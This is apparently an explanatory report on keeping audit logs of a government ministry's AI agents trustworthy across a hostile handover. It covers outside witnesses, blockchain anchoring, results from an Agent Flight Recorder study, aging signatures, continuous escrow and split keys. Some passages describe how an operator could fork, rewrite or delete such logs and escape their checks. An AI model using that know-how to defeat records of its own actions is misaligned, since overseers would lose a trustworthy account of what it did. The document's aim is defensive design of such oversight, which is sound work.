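### Public witnesses in 2026

An operator can already have a log witnessed through the Witness Network, which maintains open lists of logs. Participating witnesses add the listed logs automatically. To join a test list, Valsorda submitted a short entry with the log's public key, a contact address and a rate of 1,440 requests a day, or one a minute. Witnesses are cheap enough to run that volunteers can offer them for free.

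A state should not yet rely on these witnesses for its evidence. As of April 2026, Google was running development and staging witnesses and still preparing one for production. It tells users not to rely on the development witness for anything, since the team may reset or withdraw it without notice. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that bugs are fairly likely, though the company plans to keep the witness running for the foreseeable future. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* says the company will support its testing witness until December 2029 and change its keys every year. Someone will therefore have to keep a reliable list of old public keys for anyone who checks a signature in 2040.

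Another weakness is the witnesses' limited independence from one another. The TrustFabric team has placed 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses with custodians. The hardware and software are open to inspection, and their design is meant to reduce the risk that someone coerces the team. But because the same team is responsible for all 15 devices, a sceptical successor might reasonably treat their signatures as coming from a single witness. Transparency.dev itself calls for more independent operators.

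A ministry would probably do better with a dedicated group of witnesses, such as courts, universities and foreign archives, all running the same open software. The witnesses would need contracts and staff on call. At least some should be in countries that neither the outgoing nor the incoming government controls.

### Timestamps, newspapers and blockchains

Witnesses are one way to put a checkpoint beyond the operator's control. Another is anchoring, which means publishing the checkpoint where the operator cannot later change it, and the two combine well. According to Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, an anchor proves that a record existed in a particular form no later than a particular date. It doesn't prove that the record is true or complete, or who wrote it.

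| Where the checkpoint goes | Whom the reader has to trust | Cost | If a state captures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | The authority's clock and its signing key | Low | The authority can sign a false hash with an old date |
| Log with witnesses | Enough of the witnesses that signed both for the bank and for the successor | Low, and free from today's public witnesses | Captured witnesses can sign two versions or stop signing |
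| Newspaper | The libraries and readers who keep copies | A small advertisement per issue | The state can ban future notices but can hardly recall every copy |
| Public blockchain | The network, to keep running and not to rewrite its history | From a fraction of a cent to several dollars per anchor | The state can obstruct new anchors but can hardly alter old ones |

A timestamp authority is a company or public office that receives a hash and returns it with the time and a signature. The method is simple and well established, but the authority does not check whether the hash extends an earlier one. The ministry could have both versions of its log stamped and later produce only the stamp for the version it prefers. A national authority would also be among the first bodies a hostile government could control.

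A newspaper can also serve as an outside witness. In 1995, Surety, a company that Haber and Stornetta founded, began printing a weekly hash among the small advertisements of *The New York Times*. One printed line can cover an entire log, and readers can check it without trusting any signature. The drawback is the gap between printings, because a ministry that prints a hash every Sunday can rewrite Monday's entries until the next Sunday.

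A public blockchain is a shared ledger that many independent computers copy and extend under common rules. If the ministry anchors two different hashes for the same period under the same identity, anyone can see both. The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues treats the earlier hash as genuine and the later one as evidence of misbehaviour. As with witnesses, this works only if the ministry has announced its identity beforehand. Low-cost blockchains usually rely on one company to order transactions, and a government could press that company to refuse the ministry's anchors. Many of these chains let users bypass the company by using the more expensive main chain, so a refusal would probably only delay the anchors.

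Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the options they compare, which do not include newspapers, only a public blockchain does not require the disputing parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. They accept that a witnessed log or a timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler where the parties have already agreed on auditors. Their argument for a blockchain has some force after a hostile change of leadership, because the successor had no say in choosing the old government's witnesses. But the successor only needs to find those witnesses credible, and might well accept a list that includes foreign courts and the opposition's own experts. Since one anchor costs so little, a ministry could use both methods by collecting the witnesses' signatures on a checkpoint and then anchoring the same checkpoint in a blockchain.

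### What each layer of the Agent Flight Recorder caught

In a September 2026 study of the Agent Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer of protection contributes. They started with a plain log and added a structured format, a hash chain, a Merkle tree for every 100 events and finally anchoring on a blockchain. They attacked a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two entries.

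| Attack | Plain or structured log | With hash chain | With chain and tree | With chain, tree and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed one position out of ten, the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The tree closed this gap because the recorder had stored every entry's hash when it sealed the batch. That protection works only if the attacker leaves the stored hashes alone, and a ministry that controls the whole server could change them.

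To test fork detection, the researchers recorded and anchored one history, then made a diverging one with a separate recorder. Each history was valid by itself, like the ministry's two versions. No forked batch matched the anchored hash at any of the ten positions. Only anchoring caught the forks, but the researchers did not test witnesses, which should catch them too.

The percentages come from one fixed run with ten positions per attack, so they illustrate the logic of the design more than they measure how often it would succeed in practice. A program that imitates an agent generated the events, using a mix of tools that the researchers took from public documentation. Their only real data were 38 events from five SWE-agent runs, which they used to check speed.

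The full system took a median of 48 millionths of a second per event, compared with 20.3 for the plain log, and used 512 bytes, compared with 272. The slowest 1 per cent of events took about 30 thousandths of a second because the recorder must prepare and sign an anchor at the end of each batch. An operator could run that step in the background.

The study also planted failures in artificial logs and searched for their causes. One search looked for the safety rule that had been applied to a destructive command. Searching the text of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while searching the structured log returned only the relevant one. The researchers wrote both the failures and the searches, so investigators of a real incident should expect less clear-cut results. In a simulated dispute between two organisations, every version of the log contained the answer, but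 only the anchored version let a neutral party verify that answer without trusting either side's key or server.

### The period left open to rewriting

As with any checkpoint, entries written since the last anchor can still be rewritten, so the operator has to choose between anchoring more often and leaving entries unprotected for longer. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated this tradeoff for 100,000 events arriving at one per second.

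| Events per anchor | Longest unprotected period | Cost on Ethereum's main chain | Cost on a low-cost chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

They estimated the cost of an anchor by measuring the computing work it took in 100 transactions on a test network and multiplying that by assumed fees. Real fees fluctuate, so only the rough proportions are reliable. On the low-cost chain, anchoring is so cheap that an operator has no reason to wait. If the ministry's agents made 8,000 lookups and 400 freezes, 84 anchors would cover them all for about 19 cents. On the main chain, the same anchors would cost about $578, which is still modest for a ministry.

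Anchoring only after a set number of events works poorly if the agents work in bursts. Suppose the log is anchored every 100 events, and the agents process 450 on a Friday evening and then stop. The last 50 can still be rewritten all weekend. An operator can avoid this by also anchoring after a set time. Brömme suggests anchoring according to risk, so the ministry could anchor each freeze immediately and routine lookups in periodic batches.

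An operator may also delay anchoring on purpose, and someone outside has to notice. A delay is much easier to notice if the operator publishes checkpoints on a schedule, even when there are no new entries. Valsorda's directory publishes a new checkpoint at least once a day. If the ministry's log did the same and then stopped for the two weeks before the handover, outsiders could see the gap on the first day.

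Brömme also proposes that a monitor regularly check the stored records against their anchors and anchor its own reports. This could help date any tampering. If the log passed its check on 3 May and failed on 4 May, the successor would know which administrators' shifts to look at.

### How seals age

Many of these seals depend on signatures, which weaken as mathematics and computers improve. In the toy version of RSA, the public numbers are 33 and 3. Anyone who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can compute (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The private key is then 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. Real RSA is safe only as long as nobody can factor the large public number or break the scheme without factoring it.

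RSA keys of 1,024 bits, or about 309 digits, are becoming less safe. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors in September 2026 to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number. The same month, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) described a practical way to forge 1,024-bit signatures without factoring the key. The method also lowers the estimated security of larger keys in some uses. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made such forgeries cheaper and found a cheaper way to factor the keys, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2,048 bits and more remain secure.

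Nobody should use 1,024-bit keys for new records, but they were common in the 2000s. A file that a ministry sealed with one in 2006 would have lost its protection after about twenty years, and records may need protection for longer than that. Britain's colonial files, for example, took half a century to come to light.

Transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum* explains that witnesses become useless if anyone can forge their signatures on any checkpoint. It adds that a forger could also make an honest log look dishonest by signing a conflicting checkpoint in its name. Two contradictory checkpoints would then prove nothing, so a former minister who had kept two versions of a log could blame a forger.

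### Renewing a seal before it fails

The remedy is to have old signatures timestamped with a new method while the old method is still secure. Suppose a witness signs the ministry's checkpoint in 2026 with method A. In 2035, when experts have begun to doubt A but nobody has broken it, an archive has a timestamp authority use method B to sign the checkpoint and its signatures together. In 2040 somebody breaks A. A reader in 2050 can still accept the 2026 signature after checking the 2035 timestamp, which shows that the signature existed before anyone could have forged it. The archive will need to repeat the procedure before B is broken.

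A new timestamp from 2041 would come too late, because it would show only that the signature existed in 2041, when it could already have been a forgery. The successor would then have to rely on evidence that does not depend on signatures, such as a hash printed in a newspaper.

Renewing a signature requires only the checkpoint and the signatures on it, so any outsider who kept them can do it without the ministry's help. If the hash function is failing, the archive must also rehash the log's entries with a stronger function, because a forger might be able to find different entries that produce the old top hash. To do this, the archive needs the entries themselves or the cooperation of whoever holds them. The IETF standardised both kinds of renewal in 2007 under the name Evidence Record Syntax.

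Hash functions should need replacing much less often than signature schemes. According to Transparency.dev, the best known quantum attack would reduce a 256-bit hash to 128 bits of security, which still leaves far too many possibilities to search. Elliptic-curve signatures would fail completely against a large enough quantum computer.

C2SP's specification for witness signatures now recommends the post-quantum method ML-DSA-44 for new systems. Its signatures are 2,420 bytes instead of 64, a small burden for a log that signs once per batch. TrustFabric's staging witnesses already provide ML-DSA-44 signatures. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that a June 2026 executive order in the United States requires signatures on the most important systems to be quantum-resistant by 2031.

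New methods can fail too. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working largely alone for about 60 hours, had found a weakness in HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. The weakness reduced the work of recovering a secret key for the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of roughly 67 million. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) recounts that the designers withdrew the scheme from the US standards process.

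ML-DSA relies on structured lattices, a family of mathematical problems. Shortly before 2 December, Anthropic published a theoretical result that it said serves to "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The result has no practical consequences for today's systems, and Matishak and Martin note that the US guidance still endorses the lattice-based standards.

A ministry would be prudent not to rely on a single family of signature algorithms for records that may have to last fifty years. The witness protocol lets a checkpoint carry several signatures. If the ministry signed with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a standard whose security rests only on hash functions, a forger would have to break both.

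## Copies and escrow beyond the operator's reach

A seal that stays valid for fifty years is of little use if the entries under it are gone. Suppose the new government finds the ministry's servers wiped, but a witness still has a checkpoint for 400 entries. The government can then prove only that somebody destroyed or hid a log of that length. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave copies of the content to a separate agreement between the operator and its partners or regulator, and Crosby and Wallach also leave replication out of their design.

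Such an agreement is a form of escrow, in which an outside holder keeps a copy of the records and releases it under agreed conditions.

### Depositing entries within minutes

If the ministry hands over a copy on its last day, officials have had two weeks to edit it. With continuous deposit, each entry leaves the building within minutes of the recorder writing it. For the ministry, the procedure could look like this:

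1. The recorder encrypts each new entry and adds the hash of the encrypted text to the log.
2. Every five minutes it sends the new encrypted entries to the holder, together with a checkpoint that covers them.
3. The holder hashes what it has received, checks the result against the checkpoint, and checks that the log has only grown since the previous deposit.
4. If everything matches, the holder stores the entries and returns a signed receipt with the log's size, its top hash and the time.
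5. If no deposit arrives for ten minutes, the holder alerts a list of people outside the ministry.

On nights when there is nothing new to deposit, the recorder sends an empty deposit, so a missing one always means something is wrong. The volume of data is small. If each of the agents' 8,000 lookups and 400 freezes took up 20 kilobytes with its full content, the whole job would come to 168 megabytes.

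Once the holder has issued a receipt, wiping the ministry's servers no longer destroys the evidence. Officials can still rewrite entries before the next deposit. As with a witnessed log, the banks could prevent this by refusing any freeze order without a receipt. An outage at the holder would then stop the freezes, so the ministry would need several holders. The banks could accept a receipt from any two of them.

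The ministry's password must let it add entries but not delete or overwrite them. Some cloud services offer storage that works this way. In the strictest mode of Amazon's version, even the account's owner cannot delete a file before a set date. But the owner can close the account, which deletes the files, so the account should belong to the copy's holder rather than the ministry.

The holder must also be able to check entries that it cannot read. The Agent Flight Recorder's log contains a hash of the unencrypted content, so a holder without the key cannot tell whether the encrypted text it received belongs to that log. A ministry could send it random data for months. Hashing the encrypted text instead, as in step 1, lets the holder confirm that it has exactly what the ministry logged, though that might still decrypt to nonsense. Someone with access to the keys therefore has to decrypt a random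 sample from time to time. If 1 per cent of the entries were nonsense, decrypting 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of revealing at least one, but sampling would probably miss a single unreadable entry among thousands.

An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it. In South Africa an archivist raised one in 1993, but the destruction of records continued. Continuous deposit depends less on the response, because everything up to the last receipt is already safe. The successor loses only the record of what the agents do after the deposits stop.

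Holders cannot keep everything forever, but a holder allowed to delete old entries could also delete inconvenient ones. In Crosby and Wallach's method, each entry carries an expiry date and the tree's combined hashes cover those dates, so the holder can remove expired entries and prove that it removed nothing else.

### Why control matters more than the number of copies

Suppose the ministry's log exists in five copies, and each has a probability of 0.3 of being lost over ten years, through fire, neglect or a bankrupt holder. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five is

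0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243,

or 0.24 per cent. Now suppose there is also a probability of 0.2 that a single order, such as a decree or an instruction to one cloud company, reaches all five copies at once. The chance of losing everything becomes

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.00243 = 0.202,

or about 20 per cent. Adding more copies barely helps, because the order reaches them too. With *n* copies, an individual risk *p* and a shared risk *q*, the formula is q + (1 − q)pⁿ, which never falls below q.

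Moving copies out of the order's reach helps far more. In the last three rows of the table, each copy independently faces its own order with a probability of 0.2.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|
| Five copies that no single order can reach | 0.24% |
| Five copies within reach of one order | 20.2% |
| Ten copies within reach of one order | 20.0% |
| Five copies within reach of one order, and a sixth beyond it | 6.1% |
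| Two copies, each under a separate authority | 19.4% |
| Three copies, each under a separate authority | 8.5% |
| Five copies, each under a separate authority | 1.6% |

Two copies under separate authorities are slightly safer than ten under one. The probabilities are invented, and real orders are not fully independent, since governments cooperate and holders may rent storage from the same cloud company. But the pattern holds for any plausible numbers.

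Two copies are not really under separate control if one party could destroy both. That party might be a court, an administrator with both passwords, or a finance ministry that pays both holders. The location of the copies alone is a poor guide to who controls them, because under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can make an American provider hand over data it controls, even if the server is in Zurich.

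Extra copies also make leaks more likely. If each of five holders has a 5 per cent chance of letting its copy leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 23 per cent. That risk is tolerable only if the leaked copy is encrypted and the key does not leak with it.

### What stockbrokers promise the regulator

American stockbrokers already have to keep records in a way that gives outsiders access. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, governs how broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) store their records. The current text, in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires an electronic system either to store records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or to keep a timestamped trail of every change and deletion so that the original can be re-created. The firm must also have a backup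 set or some equivalent.

For a ministry, the more useful part of the rule is the undertakings, which are written promises to the regulator. A company that stores a broker's records must promise the SEC that it will let officials examine them and will supply copies promptly. If the broker can reach the records without the company's help, as with most cloud storage, the company may sign a milder undertaking to help the SEC or a trustee appointed to liquidate the broker as far as it can, and not to obstruct them. Such a trustee is in much the same position as a successor in government, because both take over an organisation whose former managers may have had good reasons to hide its records.

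The SEC weakened the rule in one respect in 2022. Until then, every broker with electronic records needed an outside party who could retrieve them if the firm failed to. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), one of the firm's own executives can now promise to provide access instead. This is cheaper and probably good enough for routine inspections, but after a fraud, that executive may want to block access to the records.

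SIFMA's *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, a letter from the brokers' trade group, goes further and proposes abolishing the storage companies' undertakings as well. It argues that the SEC has "rarely – if ever" used them, as InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* reported. A summary by the law firm Gibson Dunn adds that many cloud companies refuse to sign, and that they often have no independent access to their clients' data. If the SEC rarely uses the undertakings, they haven't been tested much, though brokers may still behave better because of them. The point about access is fair, because a holder cannot usefully promise to open a deposit if it has only encrypted text and no arrangement for the key.

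A ministry also differs from a broker because the new government may appoint the head of the body that supervises the ministry. A holder of the ministry's log should therefore make its promises to several bodies, such as a court, the parliament's audit office and the opposition.

### What software escrow teaches

Businesses have used escrow for decades to protect themselves if a software supplier fails. The supplier deposits its source code, which programmers need to repair or change the program, with a specialised third party. If the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program, the third party gives the code to the customer.

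Deposits have often turned out to be incomplete or out of date, and the customer discovers this only when it needs the deposit. Escrow agents therefore sell a test in which they try to build a working program from the deposit. Opening a random sample of the ministry's encrypted entries would serve the same purpose.

Contracts also commonly let the supplier object. When the customer asks for the code, the agent informs the supplier, who has a week or two to dispute that the conditions for release have been met. If the supplier does so, the agent keeps the code until an arbitrator or a court decides. This protects suppliers from false claims, but it also makes it easy for a supplier acting in bad faith to delay, and a former minister would use such a right. The agreement for the ministry's log should therefore set a deadline for settling objections and let the holder place the deposit with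 a court until then.

### Safe havens for archives

Some countries keep copies of other countries' sensitive archives. *From Expertise to International Standard* (von Arx and Schläpfer, 2021) describes one of the first that Switzerland took, a digital copy of the Guatemalan police archive that it agreed to store in 2008. Switzerland later accepted a copy of the Marshall Islands tribunal's records on nuclear test claims, because poor storage and rising seas threatened the originals. The University of Texas also has a copy of the Guatemalan archive. It received 12 million documents on hard drives in 2011, according to the Center for Research Libraries.

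A ministry that started looking for a foreign holder for its records after losing an election would be much too late, because these arrangements take time. In Justice Info's interview *Looking to keep transitional justice archives safe?*, Christian Schläpfer of the Swiss foreign ministry says that requests are increasing, but that legal and sometimes political questions slow each one down. Each arrangement needs a contract to settle who owns the records and who may read them. At the time of the interview, Switzerland held three such archives, two of which were purely security copies that nobody could consult. In June 2023 the government approved a fourth agreement of this kind, for the archive of Colombia's Truth Commission, which had finished its work ten months earlier, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Colombian Truth Commission* (2023).

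An interview in the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Colombia is also a country of hope* describes the copy as a guarantee that neither cyberattacks nor political change can erase the truth. No single copy can guarantee that, but one beyond the home government's reach can improve the odds more than several at home, as the sixth copy in the table shows.

Under the International Council on Archives' *Guiding Principles for Safe Havens for Archives at Risk* (2023), both parties to such a contract should plan for a change of government in either country and agree on what happens if either institution ceases to exist or comes under new management. The holder should be in a country with independent courts, control its own storage and make no profit from the arrangement. The principles allow storage abroad only as a last resort. A ministry storing its agent log could reasonably start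 with independent holders at home and then add one abroad, since foreign storage always carries some risk that another state's spies will read the contents.

Switzerland also has a stronger arrangement for threatened cultural property. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Safe Haven for Cultural Property* (2022) explains that the arrangement rests on a treaty between Switzerland and the other government, and that third parties cannot claim the objects while they are in Switzerland. Government logs, such as a list of frozen bank accounts, are not cultural property, but two states could agree to protect them under a similar treaty.

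### Papers taken out of Syria

The Syrian government never agreed to deposit its records. Early in the civil war that began in 2011, international investigators, whose group is now called the Commission for International Justice and Accountability, trained Syrians to collect documents from captured government and security offices. They smuggled the papers abroad at great personal risk. By 2016 the group had about 600,000 pages at a secret location in Europe, including minutes of the committee that coordinated the crackdown on protesters. German judges heard evidence from the collection years before Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

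The rescuers could take papers only from offices that rebels had captured, so the collection reflects the course of the war as well as the government's conduct. The papers had signatures, stamps and handwritten notes, which helped experts judge whether they were genuine. A smuggled agent log would have none of these, so experts would need a matching checkpoint to make that judgment.

### Model providers as accidental holders

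The provider of an outside model already has copies that the ministry cannot edit. Dai and colleagues used copies like these to check the second account. But the provider never agreed to keep them for a successor, and most expire by default within about a month.

OpenAI says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it never retains prompts or answers from customers of its zero-retention service. Agents on classified networks may also leave no copy with the provider if the government runs the model on its own isolated machines. The agents with the most sensitive tasks are therefore the least likely to leave a copy with an outsider.

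A copyright lawsuit against OpenAI shows how far a court can go to preserve such data. In January 2025, *The New York Times* and other publishers complained that the company was deleting chat logs that might contain evidence. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, at first refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, and asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had still not said that it would. On 13 May, the court ordered it to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

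OpenAI fought the order. At a hearing two weeks later, Wang said the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, refused to reconsider it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025). The two sides then agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve data as of 26 September 2025. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

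In January 2026 Stein upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million of the logs. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards: the sample was a tiny part of the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI had to remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the plaintiffs could use the data.

The case is only partly encouraging for a successor. It shows that a provider can set aside an enormous volume of data for months and restrict access to a small team, so a deliberate deposit would be technically feasible. But the order came nearly four months after the complaint, and the logs OpenAI deleted in the meantime were lost. Because logs were deleted after 30 days, an order in mid-May could preserve them only from mid-April onward, which fits OpenAI's description of the stored data as covering April to September.

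The court's order also did not cover the customers who most resemble a ministry. According to OpenAI, it excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and could not affect zero-retention customers because they had no stored data to preserve. Removing identifying details made sense in a copyright case, but a successor investigating the frozen accounts would need the names.

A ministry could instead pay its provider to keep the model traffic for ten years. This would preserve a useful extra copy of part of the record, but the provider has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with whoever runs the ministry.

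### When the holder should open the deposit

A holder needs to know in advance when to release a deposit and to whom. Controlling decryption separately from release limits the damage if the holder releases the deposit by mistake.

| Condition | Advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Court order | A judge can weigh the investigation against privacy and release only the relevant entries | The government replaces the judges, two courts give opposite orders, or the case takes years |
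| Legislative vote | Elected members decide in public | The majority protects the government, or the government dissolves the parliament |
| Fixed date | Nobody has to make a decision, so nobody can block it | The date comes too late for a prosecution, or so early that it exposes people under investigation |
| Missed sign of life | It works even if the people who would ask for the records are in prison | An accident opens the deposit, or a government with the sender's key keeps it closed |

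A parliamentary vote to request the ministry's log is more useful if a minority can win it. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. A similar threshold would let an opposition request the log without support from the governing party.

A dead man's switch, which opens the deposit when an expected message fails to arrive, needs careful settings. Suppose an independent inspector has to send the holder a signed message every week, and illness or a network failure prevents one message in a hundred. The chance of at least one missed message in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41 per cent, so a holder that reacted to the first miss would soon open the deposit for no reason. If it waited for three misses in a row, the chance would fall to about 0.005 per cent. These figures assume that the misses are independent,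 but a long illness could cause several in a row. Waiting also gives a hostile government three weeks to find the holder.

It would be safer to let any of several conditions start a release, but to have a person at the holder confirm each release, because requests can be forged. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who posed as police officers and sent forged emergency requests. A holder can protect itself by calling the court back on a number it already has, announcing the request publicly and waiting a few days before releasing anything.

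Holders are also subject to the law of their own country, whatever they have promised. From 2001, Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, who believed that nobody would hear the tapes while they were alive. In 2011, American prosecutors subpoenaed some of the tapes on behalf of the British authorities, and the courts made the college hand over part of the collection. The college had not planned for a court order that overrode the agreed release condition. Encryption would have kept the tapes private only if the college could not decrypt them itself. If the police seize the disks, the successor needs another copy elsewhere.

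A holder can also run out of money. In September 2013 Nirvanix, an American cloud storage company, told its customers that they had about two weeks to retrieve their data before it closed. A ministry in the middle of a hostile handover might not even try to retrieve its records. The agreement should name a second holder that takes over automatically. The ministry should also pay for storage years in advance, because a new government could otherwise end the arrangement by not paying the bill.

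The most direct way to attack an outside copy is to outlaw it. In May 2019 Guatemala's interior minister, Enrique Degenhart, announced that foreign institutions could not hold a complete set of the police archive, and threatened legal action over the copies in Switzerland and Texas. According to Doyle (2019), he argued that the files contained sensitive national security information. Doyle pointed out that the access law Degenhart cited forbids classifying as confidential any information about investigations of crimes against humanity or violations of fundamental rights.

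Degenhart could not reach the hard drives, but the government could act against the people who had sent them. It had already dismissed the archive's long-time director, Gustavo Meoño, in 2018, and in July 2019 it dismissed the head of the national archives, Anna Carla Ericastilla. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the government accused both of abuse of authority, partly because they had made agreements with foreign partners such as the University of Texas. Meoño left the country. After a public outcry and a court injunction, the government let the culture ministry keep control of the archive for another five years, but its staff had shrunk from hundreds to 35.

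A government can also use the deposit agreement itself to get records back. The International Council on Archives' principles require a holder to return records to the country of origin if the institution that sent them asks, unless the agreement provides otherwise. A new minister could therefore take control of that institution and ask for everything back. For a digital log, the agreement should require the holder to give any lawful successor a copy but delete nothing before the agreed date, whoever asks.

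A new government could still order the ministry to stop making deposits, but the holder's alarm would go off within ten minutes, and the earlier entries would remain where they were. To protect officials from charges like those Meoño and Ericastilla faced, a law passed well before any change of leadership should require the deposits, and software should make them automatically. No archivist would then have to decide to send the records abroad, or answer personally for doing so.

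## Who should hold the keys

The outside holder in that arrangement stores entries it cannot read, so someone else must hold the key. The ministry should not hold it alone, because its officials could destroy it before the handover. But if the new government alone holds it, the new ministers can read the finances of 400 people on their first day in office.

### Five powers over one log

Decrypting is one of five powers over a log, and the same administrator often has all of them.

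| Power | What an outgoing leadership could do with it | What an incoming leadership could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing entries | Leave out freezes, or record approvals that nobody gave | Add an order from the former minister |
| Signing checkpoints | Sign two versions of the log and hand over the cleaner one | Sign a harsher version with an old date |
| Storing copies | Wipe them, or claim to have lost them | Withhold entries that would help the accused |
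| Decrypting | Destroy the key, or learn what investigators will find and warn friends | Search the files for material to use against opponents |
| Authorising deletion | Order a purge that looks like routine clearing | Erase signs that its own people took part |

The powers are more dangerous when the same officials hold more than one. Officials who can both write entries and sign checkpoints can prepare a false log that passes every check. If they can both store the copies and authorise deletion, they can delete the log and issue the authorisation themselves.

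Whoever receives the agent's orders could write part of the record. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each service an agent calls sign a receipt with its own key, encrypt it and publish it in a witnessed log. In the ministry's case, the banks would write these receipts, and the ministry would never have the banks' signing keys. But issuing receipts is voluntary, and Figuera accepts that no service has a reason to do so today.

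The power to delete is harder to give away, because operators have good reasons to clear out old data. *aiAuthZ* at least makes deletions visible. When the retention period ends, the system wipes an entry's encrypted content but keeps its hashes and recorded decision, and adds a new entry about the wiping. The hash chain still verifies afterwards. A purge in the ministry's last two weeks would therefore destroy the content but leave a dated trace.

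### A separate key for each record

If one key opens the whole log, an investigator who needs the file on account 117 gets the other 399 as well. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by deriving a separate key for every event:

batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)

event key = HKDF(batch key, event number)

HKDF is a standard function that makes many keys from one secret and, like a hash, works in only one direction. Someone with one event's key cannot work out the batch key or any other event's key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can get exactly three keys. In a log of 8,400 entries, the ministry would hand over 21 keys to open the file on one frozen account, one for the freeze order and one for each of the twenty lookups.

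The scheme fails if somebody seizes a higher-level key. The batch key opens every event in its batch (100 events in the researchers' tests), and the master secret opens everything. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore promise selective disclosure only in a cooperative audit, not when a court or government compels the operator to surrender the batch key. Such compulsion is quite likely after a hostile change of leadership.

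The alternative is to create an unrelated random key for each record. *TRUST* (2026), a design in which many outside auditors check an AI system's reasoning, encrypts each step with its own key. An auditor receives the keys to one step and the steps immediately before it, so no auditor can read the whole. The ministry's recorder could similarly encrypt each entry with a fresh key, lock that key with a public key belonging to outside key holders, and erase its own copy of the fresh key. Only the outside holders' matching private key could then unlock it, so officials who seized the recorder could not read old entries.

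This moves the risk to the private key, which now decrypts everything. Figuera's receipts have the same problem. The service encrypts them so that only the agent's owner can read them, and if the owner loses the key, the old receipts become unreadable. Figuera leaves key escrow for later versions. If the owner were the ministry, an outgoing minister could make every bank's published receipts unreadable by destroying one key.

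### Splitting a key

A threshold scheme splits a key among *n* holders so that any *t* of them can use it and fewer than *t* cannot. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, they would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead gives each holder a single number.

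Shamir's secret sharing relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. Suppose the key is 42 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The software picks two random numbers, here 10 and 3, and computes 42 + 10x + 3x² with a different nonzero value of x for each holder. It divides each result by 97 and keeps the remainder as that holder's share.

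| Holder (x) | 42 + 10x + 3x² | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 74 | 74 |
| 3 | 99 | 2 |
| 4 | 130 | 33 |
| 5 | 167 | 70 |

Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover the key by computing 3 × 55 − 3 × 74 + 2 = −55 and adding 97, which gives 42. Holders 2, 3 and 4 need different multipliers, which anyone can work out from the holder numbers. They compute 6 × 74 − 8 × 2 + 3 × 33 = 527, and dividing that by 97 leaves a remainder of 42 again.

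Holders 1 and 2 learn nothing about the key by combining only their two shares. The missing third share could be any number from 0 to 96, and each possibility leads to a different key, so all 97 keys remain equally likely. Real schemes replace 97 with a prime number dozens of digits long.

Whoever creates the shares could keep a copy of the key or hand out shares that don't work, so the ministry should not create them. The holders can generate the key jointly, so that nobody ever has all of it. They can also open a record without assembling the key. Each holder applies a share to the locked record key and returns a partial result, and enough partial results together unlock that one record.

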